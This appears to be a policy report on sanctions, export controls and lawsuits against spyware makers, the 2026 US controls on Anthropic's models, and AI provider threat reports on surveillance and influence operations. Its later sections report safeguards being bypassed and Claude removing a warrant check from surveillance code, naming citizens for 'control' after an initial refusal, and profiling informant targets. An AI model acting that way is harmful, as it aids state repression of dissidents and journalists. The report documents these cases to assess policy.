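| Government purchasing ban | Sales to federal agencies | Sales to everyone else |

An Entity List entry does the most damage to a company that needs American parts. A spyware developer mainly needs programmers, software flaws, and ordinary phones and computers, which it can often buy through an intermediary. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that a listing also seriously damages a company's reputation. For a spyware company, that damage may matter more than the licence requirement.

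The Israeli spyware maker Candiru has been on the Entity List since 2021, yet the American firm Integrity Partners invested in it in early 2025. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls this a contradiction and a critical enforcement gap. The gap seems to be in the measure itself rather than its enforcement, because the Entity List restricts exports to Candiru but does not stop Americans from buying a share of it. An asset freeze would have blocked the investment.

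Visa bans are the hardest to assess. In February 2024, the State Department announced a policy of refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and it applied the policy to 13 people that April. It did not publish their names, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them changed jobs or customers.

### Chinese camera and face-recognition companies

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department could list the companies even though no Wassenaar entry covered most of their products.

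The listing did not stop Hikvision from growing. Its reported revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. It might have grown faster without the listing, but it had a huge domestic market, and US objections were not going to keep the Chinese police from buying cameras.

SenseTime's experience suggests that restricting a company's access to capital can affect it more than restricting its access to components. In December 2021, more than two years after the company's Entity List entry, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but completed it before the end of the month. Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers and helped to replace the American money.

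### NSO and Candiru

*Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) reports that NSO and Candiru became the first spyware vendors on the Entity List when the Commerce Department added them in November 2021. The department also listed two companies that supply the spyware trade, COSEINC and Positive Technologies, at the same time. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that licence applications for NSO and Candiru would face a presumption of denial.

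NSO's finances then got much worse. The credit rating agency Moody's downgraded the company's debt within weeks and warned of a growing risk of default. In August 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. The company told an American court in 2025 that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

The Entity List can't be credited with all of this, because any of several other events could also have lost NSO customers. The Pegasus Project had come out less than four months before the listing, WhatsApp was already suing NSO, Apple sued later that November, and Israel reportedly shortened its list of eligible buyers. No public data separate the effects of these events, and NSO does not publish a customer list that researchers could use to try.

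One episode does suggest that the listing, or at least the American hostility behind it, harmed NSO. L3Harris, a rich and respectable US defence contractor, explored buying NSO's hacking technology in 2022 but gave up because the White House objected publicly.

That attitude was less of an obstacle by 2025. In October, NSO confirmed that an American investment group had taken control of it, and press reports named the film producer Robert Simonds as the group's leader. The company then appointed David Friedman, Donald Trump's first ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. The change of ownership did not automatically remove NSO from the US blacklist, and *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, June 2026) still described the company as blacklisted by the US government.

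A listing also does not cover people who leave the listed company. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found Hulio involved in a network of cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues. If those ventures sell defensive software, that is a good outcome. But the Entity List entry names NSO, so an American supplier could not use it to identify a new company with the same engineers.

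### WhatsApp's case against NSO

In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued NSO that October. NSO first argued that it shared the legal immunity of its government customers. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

*WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. One of NSO's servers had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

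The judge considered the punitive award excessive and cut it in October 2025 to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The compensation was small because it covered only WhatsApp's own costs in dealing with the attack. It excluded the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had hacked, since they were not plaintiffs. Tying the punitive award to that figure made the total affordable for a company whose individual contracts can be worth millions.

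The injunction issued at the same time was potentially more serious. It requires NSO to do the following:

- stop developing, using or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, unless WhatsApp agrees in writing
- stop creating WhatsApp accounts, whether directly or through anybody else
- destroy code that depends on WhatsApp, and data taken from it

NSO had argued that an injunction could put it out of business, and it appealed. It was still operating a year later. In June 2026 WhatsApp went back to court and asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had again tried to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links.

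On 16 October 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on a statement from one investigator at its parent company, Meta, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. His grounds, quoted in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), included registration patterns, device information and connections to known NSO infrastructure. He did not disclose the details because WhatsApp feared that spyware companies would learn how to avoid detection. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" and had not produced the "clear and convincing evidence" that contempt requires. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

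Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its own suit in September 2024 over a similar worry. The objection is serious, but a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it has no chance to answer. Courts can restrict who sees sensitive material, though the other side's lawyers normally have to see enough to contest it.

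An AI provider that links an account to an intelligence service relies on much the same kind of undisclosed signals. It can close the account without persuading a judge, so it can act much faster than WhatsApp did, but the customer and the public have little way of telling whether it was right.

### Intellexa and its founder

Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, was a harder target than NSO because it was several companies. In July 2023 the Commerce Department blacklisted four of them, in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, two named Intellexa and two named Cytrox. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five companies and two people: the founder, Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, whom it called "a corporate off-shoring specialist", according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. That September it sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands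 company that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions.

Predator's servers went offline in March 2024, but the security firm Recorded Future had published details of them only days before the Treasury imposed sanctions. Operators have to replace servers exposed in a public report, with or without sanctions. New servers appeared within months. In 2025 Recorded Future found signs of a previously unknown customer in Mozambique, and that December Google's researchers reported that Intellexa was still exploiting newly discovered software flaws.

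The Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the seven people on 30 December 2025. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* identifies them as Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. The department told Satter of Reuters that the three had petitioned for reconsideration and each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium".

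If that is accurate, it is the clearest success in the record. Sanctions are supposed to make people leave, and they have little reason to if leaving can't get them off the list. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people it delisted really broke with Intellexa or only changed job titles. Dilian remained under sanctions.

Greece has gone further than the United States against Dilian personally. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that an Athens court convicted him and three others in February of breaching the confidentiality of personal data in 2020 and 2021. Each was sentenced to 126 years and eight months, capped at eight years in practice, pending an appeal hearing in December 2026. Dilian calls the conviction unfounded and argues that he sold only to governments, which were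 responsible for how they used the technology.

That defence raises an awkward question for the Greek state about which government was the customer. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis's government denies political involvement in the wiretapping. But in July 2026 Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, asked prosecutors to reopen a shelved investigation. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that Kesses cited an Israeli court filing in which Dilian admitted selling Predator to the Greek authorities.

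Other victims have taken legal action themselves rather than wait for prosecutors. Eight are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, and a court is due to hear the case in April 2027. Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports that the journalist Thanasis Koukakis has gone to the European Court of Human Rights. Both the national intelligence service and someone using Predator had put him under surveillance.

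### The American government as a customer

President Joe Biden signed an executive order in March 2023 restricting federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. Officials said spyware had hit, or probably hit, at least 50 American government staff in at least ten countries, so the order protected American interests as well as foreign dissidents.

A US agency may not make operational use of spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. Use against journalists or activists to suppress dissent counts against a product. An agency can still buy spyware for testing, and its head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. A vendor can improve its position by cancelling contracts with abusive customers, so it has a commercial reason to do so.

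In September 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon, an Israeli company that makes the spyware Graphite. Officials paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order. Around the same time, the American firm AE Industrial Partners invested in Paragon. The Italian government used Graphite to spy on human rights defenders, according to Graham and colleagues.

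ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reported in July 2026 that the agency had bought spyware that can secretly take control of phones and collect messages, photos and locations. Peters is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees homeland security.

The purchase does not by itself prove that ICE broke the order, which leaves agencies to judge the risk of each product. But the pause and the purchase took place under the same order and different administrations, and a senator was left asking for the reasons.

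### Renamed firms, resellers and moves abroad

Roberts and colleagues tried to map the whole market and found 435 entities in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023. Most of these do not make spyware:

| Type of entity | Number |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 179 |
| Investors | 95 |
| Vendors | 49 |
| Subsidiaries | 36 |
| Holding companies | 32 |
| Partner firms | 24 |
| Suppliers | 20 |

The map helps explain why a list of names goes out of date. Vendors regularly change names and corporate structures, and the same founders turn up in several companies. Hacking Team now operates as Memento Labs, and Candiru as Saito Tech. Vendors also spread across countries, so an official in one country sees a holding company, an official in another sees a developer, and neither sees the sale. A government therefore has to list every part, as the United States tried to do with Intellexa. Subsidiaries abroad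 aren't proof of evasion, since plenty of ordinary firms have them for tax or hiring.

Resellers hide the connection between the vendor and the buyer. Graham and colleagues identify ten in Mexico alone, which sold NSO's Pegasus spyware to government agencies there. Some of them appear to have written misleading contracts that concealed both the product and NSO's role. The Italian company RCS Lab sold Hacking Team's software to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan from as early as 2012, and later produced its own spyware.

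Researchers know about the Mexican and Italian resellers largely because of leaks, hacks and a later Mexican government's release of documents. Graham told Tech Policy Press that the usefulness of intermediaries "rests in remaining opaque". A follow-up brief, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), warns that some intermediaries also support legitimate security research, so a blanket ban would also do damage.

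The 2025 edition of the map lists 561 entities, including 130 additions. This is weak evidence that the market grew by a quarter in a year, because only 43 of the additions date from 2024 and the researchers had missed many of the others the first time. Coverage is poorest in some of the most important countries, because company registries in Israel, India and Mexico contain little or no useful information. The increase in American investors from 11 to 31 is more striking, because all 20 new investors date from 2024, when the US government was already sanctioning spyware companies.

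Roberts and colleagues recommend "Know Your Vendor" rules, better public registries of who owns companies, and publication of export licences. They also want more protection against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Such lawsuits can make it harder for officials to name a company, because people cannot safely publish what it does. Techdirt describes how the Indian company Appin persuaded a court in India to make Reuters take down an investigation into its alleged hacking for hire, and how Reuters later got the investigation restored. In September 2026 American lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to blacklist Appin.

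Like a blacklist entry, a ban on an AI account applies to a named customer. That customer may return under a new company or through a reseller whose account is in good standing, so the provider will have to recognise the work being requested rather than the customer's name.

### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on how commercial hacking tools should be made, sold, bought and used. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025. Bromley and Brockmann count 27 states that have endorsed it, including the United States, Japan, Germany, Italy and Greece.

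The code is voluntary, and its export-control commitments leave states a lot of discretion. States promise to apply national rules to transfers "to the extent possible", to apply export controls "where applicable", and to explore opportunities to update them. The code doesn't define the tools it covers. Officials have indicated that they mean spyware, hacking for hire, and software flaws and exploits, but a government that wants to exempt a local company's product could argue that the code doesn't cover it.

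Israel and India, two of the three countries with the most spyware makers, have not endorsed the code. Bulgaria, which licensed Circles, has not endorsed it either. Several endorsers have had spyware scandals of their own. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether this makes them hypocrites or the governments with the most to learn.

The code has one advantage over American sanctions because it addresses buyers. A vendor can replace a lost supplier more easily than a lost customer, and the governments that endorsed the code are customers. The code does not oblige these 27 governments to stop buying from companies that also sell to abusive agencies, but if they did, they could have the effect on the wider market that the American purchasing order was meant to have in one country.

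### What changed behaviour

Financial pressure seems to have had more effect than restrictions on supplies. NSO lost a prospective American owner in 2022, SenseTime had to find new investors, and three people told the Treasury that they had cut ties with Intellexa. There is no comparable evidence that a spyware company stopped operating because it could not get American technology. None of the measures put NSO, Candiru or Intellexa out of business.

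All the American measures except the lawsuit depended on the executive branch. The officials who impose a listing or a sanction can also remove it, usually without justifying the decision in court, and they can stop enforcing a purchasing rule without repealing it. Companies can plan for such changes, and an investor who bought a stake in a blacklisted vendor at a low price in 2025 could reasonably hope that a friendlier administration would raise its value.

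WhatsApp's case has continued through two changes of president because the plaintiff is a private company with its own reasons to pursue it. But the case has taken seven years and a lot of money, and it protects only WhatsApp's servers, so NSO can still attack phones by other routes.

Criminal prosecution can reach the officials who bought and used spyware, while American sanctions on vendors do not. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. The alleged abuses took place under the previous government, and Tusk says he was one of the targets. In Greece, the party that was in power during the wiretapping still governs. The court there has convicted people linked to the vendor, but Kesses alleges gaps in the prosecutors' investigation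 and political pressure in favour of those convicted, according to *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (Dnews, 2026).

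## When the software stays on the seller's servers, 2024 to 2026

A spyware company can sell to a foreign police force without sending it any software. The company keeps the program on a server and gives the police a login to read the results over the internet. This arrangement, known as software as a service, works like webmail. Export law fits it badly because it normally requires a licence when a controlled item leaves the country, and a hosted program may never leave.

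The Wassenaar wording on intrusion software adds to the problem because it does not control the program on the victim's phone. If the supplier keeps the command system in its own country, the only software that crosses the border may be the part that needs no licence.

### What counts as an export

Kolja Brockmann and Lauriane Héau examined hosted surveillance software in a February 2025 analysis for SIPRI. They identify four points at which an export might take place:

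1. The software company uploads its program to a cloud server, which may belong to another company.
2. Whoever controls access, usually the software company, lets the customer in.
3. The server's owner gets access to the program for maintenance.
4. The customer downloads the data that the program has collected.

An authority deciding whether any of these needs a licence may have to find out where the server and all three parties are, who really controlled access, and who received it.

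Governments disagree about how much the server's location matters. Germany's licensing authority, BAFA, requires a licence to upload controlled software to a server outside the EU, and may require another to give a user outside the EU access to it. The Netherlands and Britain give more weight to the user's location than to the server's.

The United States has indicated that hosted access is not in itself an export if end-to-end encryption prevents the server's owner from accessing the software. This does not apply if the recipient is on the Entity List or the server is in a country under an arms embargo. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three Commerce Department advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 treat remote access to cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred.

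The table shows what these positions would probably mean for a company hosting a controlled spyware system. For the EU states, "abroad" means outside the EU.

| Server | Customer | Germany | Netherlands and Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Abroad | Possible licence for giving access | Licence | No licence |
| Abroad | At home | Licence for the upload | No licence | No licence if encrypted |
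| Abroad | Abroad | Licence for the upload, possibly another for access | Licence | No licence if encrypted |

A supplier with offices in several countries could choose the arrangement that suits it, and Brockmann and Héau warn that the differences create loopholes. Germany and the Netherlands disagree even though the same EU regulation binds both. The American condition, encryption, stops the cloud company's staff from copying the spyware, but it does not protect a dissident from the police customer, who logs in as usual.

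Even a clear rule would be difficult to enforce. Investigators would have to prove that the supplier gave access to a particular customer, and the records might be on a server in a third country. Bromley and Maletta point out that controls on electronic transfers require skills such as digital forensics, which smaller states may not have.

Brockmann and Héau found that the extent of hosting by surveillance sellers was not well known, and later in 2025 Bromley and Maletta were still urging the EU to find out. EU officials were drafting common guidelines on electronic transfers in early 2025, but Brockmann and Héau thought states were unlikely to agree on a single approach to hosted software.

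### Hacking for hire and technical support

A customer can also do without the software. In hacking for hire, the client names a target, and the contractor breaks into the target's email and sends back the messages. If the contractor's tools never leave its office, there is no export of a controlled item to license.

The Wassenaar and EU export control lists cover "technical assistance", which means the instruction, training and consulting needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This excludes routine technical support, but Bromley and Brockmann think it could cover some aspects of hacking for hire. A contractor may therefore need a licence to train a foreign intelligence unit to operate spyware, but might not need one to do the spying for it.

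Germany went further in 2015 by adding controls on technical support for surveillance tools already exported. Spyware needs continual updates, so an authority with this power could reconsider a customer after delivery, when evidence of abuse is more likely to exist. Bromley and Brockmann suggest that the German controls might also cover more of the activities involved in hacking for hire. A government official they interviewed was doubtful, because export controls mainly concern items and are poorly suited to services. Bromley and Brockmann point to Switzerland's licensing of private security firms that work abroad as an alternative. Switzerland could regulate hired hackers in the same way.

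Much of what AI customers buy is more like hacking for hire than a spyware sale. If an officer uploads a thousand social media posts and asks a hosted model to sort the authors by political leaning, he receives the analysis but not the tool that produced it. A control list of surveillance products would therefore not cover the transaction.

### What a host can see, and why it may not look

A supplier that hosts its software keeps powers it would lose by shipping it. The customer's commands pass through the supplier's servers, so the supplier can log them. After a complaint, NSO had to ask its customers for their usage logs, whereas a host could check its own. A host can also update the software for every customer at once and stop the service without anyone's cooperation.

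A secretive customer would object to these powers. An intelligence agency has good reason not to show a foreign company its list of targets, because an employee could leak the list or the company's own government could demand it. There is little public evidence of how spyware buyers negotiate over this, but AI companies have met the same objection from much less secretive customers.

When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". Techdirt reports that businesses could previously negotiate for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and that the new policy scared away some large companies that did not want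 their source code held elsewhere. If companies object to Anthropic keeping their code for a month, a spy agency is unlikely to let it keep the names of its targets.

Suppliers have their own reason to agree to secrecy. In most EU states, the catch-all control requires an exporter to report an intended misuse only if it is aware of it, and a host that keeps no logs is less likely to be aware. To prove deliberate ignorance, an authority would have to show that the company deleted its logs to avoid finding out. The company could reply that it was protecting its client's confidentiality, and it could have had both motives.

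A government could settle the matter by requiring logs as a condition of the licence, but only if its law treated hosted access as an export.

### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States treated hosted access as an export, in a case unrelated to surveillance. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

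Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This resembles the part of the EU catch-all under which an authority informs an exporter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

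According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, based on a copy of the letter, that officials feared this kind of diversion. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

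The letter followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

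Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover. No export authority could have withdrawn a shipped product so completely. Nationality was a poor proxy for danger, since the letter restricted a Canadian office worker and a Russian intelligence officer alike.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models and work with the government on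 future releases. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another part of the settlement. To restore access, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The legal question remains open. If the older advisory opinions are right, giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is not an export, so there was no export for the department to license. Congress was already considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department this authority, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers. The customer dropped the case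 once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

Four members of Congress also asked why the department had singled out this model. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Relations between the company and the administration were already bad. Reuters reports that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

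Kessler confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and said that none had to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Acting by private letter let the government move within days of a release, but it left other AI companies with no published standard to follow.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The second American measure controls the chips in the data centre. These are physical goods that cross borders, so the measure avoids the question of whether logging in is an export. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop them from training advanced AI models this way. The rule took effect on 19 November.

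An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them.

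If a data centre takes on such customers after delivery, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Surveillance licensing has mostly not covered changes after delivery.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chipmakers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. This duty is firmer than the one the EU's guidelines place on surveillance exporters, and it covers the buyer's ownership and control, which those guidelines largely neglect.

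However, the rule sorts customers by who owns them and how much computing power they use. This part of it exempts only one use, commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The bureau lists cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation" among the military and intelligence activities that worry it, but a customer's record of spying on journalists does not trigger the licence requirement. A police force in a country outside the listed group could rent as much computing power as it liked.

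The same rule removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and in May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing it. The threshold also exempts small users, such as the consultant who designed Lakana 360 with a single Claude subscription.

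## Surveillance and influence work found on AI services, 2024 to 2026

The public knows about the Malian consultant because Anthropic publishes threat reports on misuse it has found and stopped. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025.

The users in these reports had a model write software that later runs without the model, analyse data about people, or produce messages such as articles, social media posts and chat replies.

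Closing an account stops further analysis and messages, because the user needs the model to produce them. A police analyst who loses access to Claude can't use it to sort tomorrow's posts, but he keeps his existing dossiers and can look for another model. Software already written with the model's help keeps working on the user's own computers, much as an interception system keeps working after its manufacturer loses an export licence.

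### Software for Mali and Iran

Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls from Mali's three mobile networks. Anthropic reports that the system can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals against the national biometric register.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on a phone number. The check is now off by default, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. A request to remove a warrant check is much harder to explain innocently than a request for code that stores call records, which could belong to a billing system.

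The finished platform does not depend on Claude, so the consultant lost only Claude's help with repairs and new features, which another model might provide. Anthropic cites findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not identify anyone the services found through Lakana 360.

The two Iranian units behind the 16 banned accounts both supplied data to a case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". One unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build tools that identify people from their phone numbers or messaging accounts. It also used Claude to build a bot that files mass complaints on Telegram. The unit's main product was a Firefox extension that looked like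 a prayer-times utility and harvested identities from social networks. The extension had already been released, and closing the unit's accounts did not remove it from anyone's browser.

The other unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, and it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The ban ended the analysis, but the interface presumably still works.

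The surveillance cases OpenAI has reported mostly involve writing documents. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a social media listening tool. The operators claimed the tool was for Chinese security forces, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The same report describes two later users. One wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The other, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs.

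Neither user ran the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not establish whether any agency had used either system. A ban at this stage may come early enough to matter, but a banned user can still give a finished proposal to any programmer.

### Dossiers and watch lists

The Chinese cases in Anthropic's report mainly involve analysis. One religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic attributes the work to a group of accounts aligned with the Chinese government, and one user had said they worked as a state information security officer. Claude translated sources and filled in templates on Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong practitioners. The templates covered each person's scandals and leverage that officials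 could exploit. Anthropic reports no refusals in these cases either.

Three other accounts belonged to people working on "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for suppressing unrest and dissent:

- A city's cyber police unit built an automated system with Claude that queried a government surveillance database and produced daily reports on sensitive incidents.
- A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive summonses and close monitoring.
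- A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents overseas, and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It turned its method into a manual for colleagues.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards were inconsistent in these cases, and that Claude complied across many sessions in one of them without intervention. The bans stopped the daily reports, at least on Claude. The police and the bureau still have the ten names and the manual, and the manual's method would probably work with another model.

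Another Chinese operation used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity and turn them into government briefings. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor ran it. Anthropic began mapping a wider network after it found a second group of accounts tied to the same user, so the user may have had more accounts in reserve.

In a fourth Chinese case, a user wanted informants close to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude used conversations that other software had extracted from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who might be open to an approach because of debt, disillusionment or separation from their families. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the user did not speak, and translated the replies as they came in. Claude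 declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Banning the user ended the live translation, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

Commercial surveillance companies have also used AI services for this kind of work. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account run by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The user had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, about 25 posts at a time, and prepared more than 255 fake accounts. In 2023 Forbidden Stories journalists had described a very similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Their reporting makes this one of the better-supported attributions. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that S2T had carried out the later stages,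 such as phishing, against real people.

### Propaganda offices, state media and firms for hire

Influence operators were among the first misusers that OpenAI described publicly. Its May 2024 report covered the Chinese network Spamouflage, the Russian campaign Doppelganger, an Iranian group and the Israeli company STOIC, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). The operators mostly used the models to write and translate articles, posts and comments. Spamouflage also used them to debug code for a website targeting Chinese dissidents, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

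By 2026 some operators were using models to run their entire operations. The table lists the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report. The last column gives Anthropic's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6.

| Who ran it | What Claude did | How Anthropic found it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking coordinator at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts requiring loyalty to Russia | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
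| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Continuing investigations | 2 |
| A platform linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology firm | Built voter-targeting tools for Malaysia and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Internal detection | 2 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Edited articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Internal detection | None given |
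| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and personas | Internal investigation | 3 |
| One person in rural Bangladesh | Invented news favouring the Awami League party | Internal investigation | 3 |
| People tied to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonated a real activist in live chats | Internal investigation | 2 |
| A Kenyan marketer | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
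| A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council | Internal investigation | 3 |

Anthropic describes outright refusals in only two of these cases. In the Central African Republic case, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants and so provoke security forces into acting against them. The coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording and kept building.

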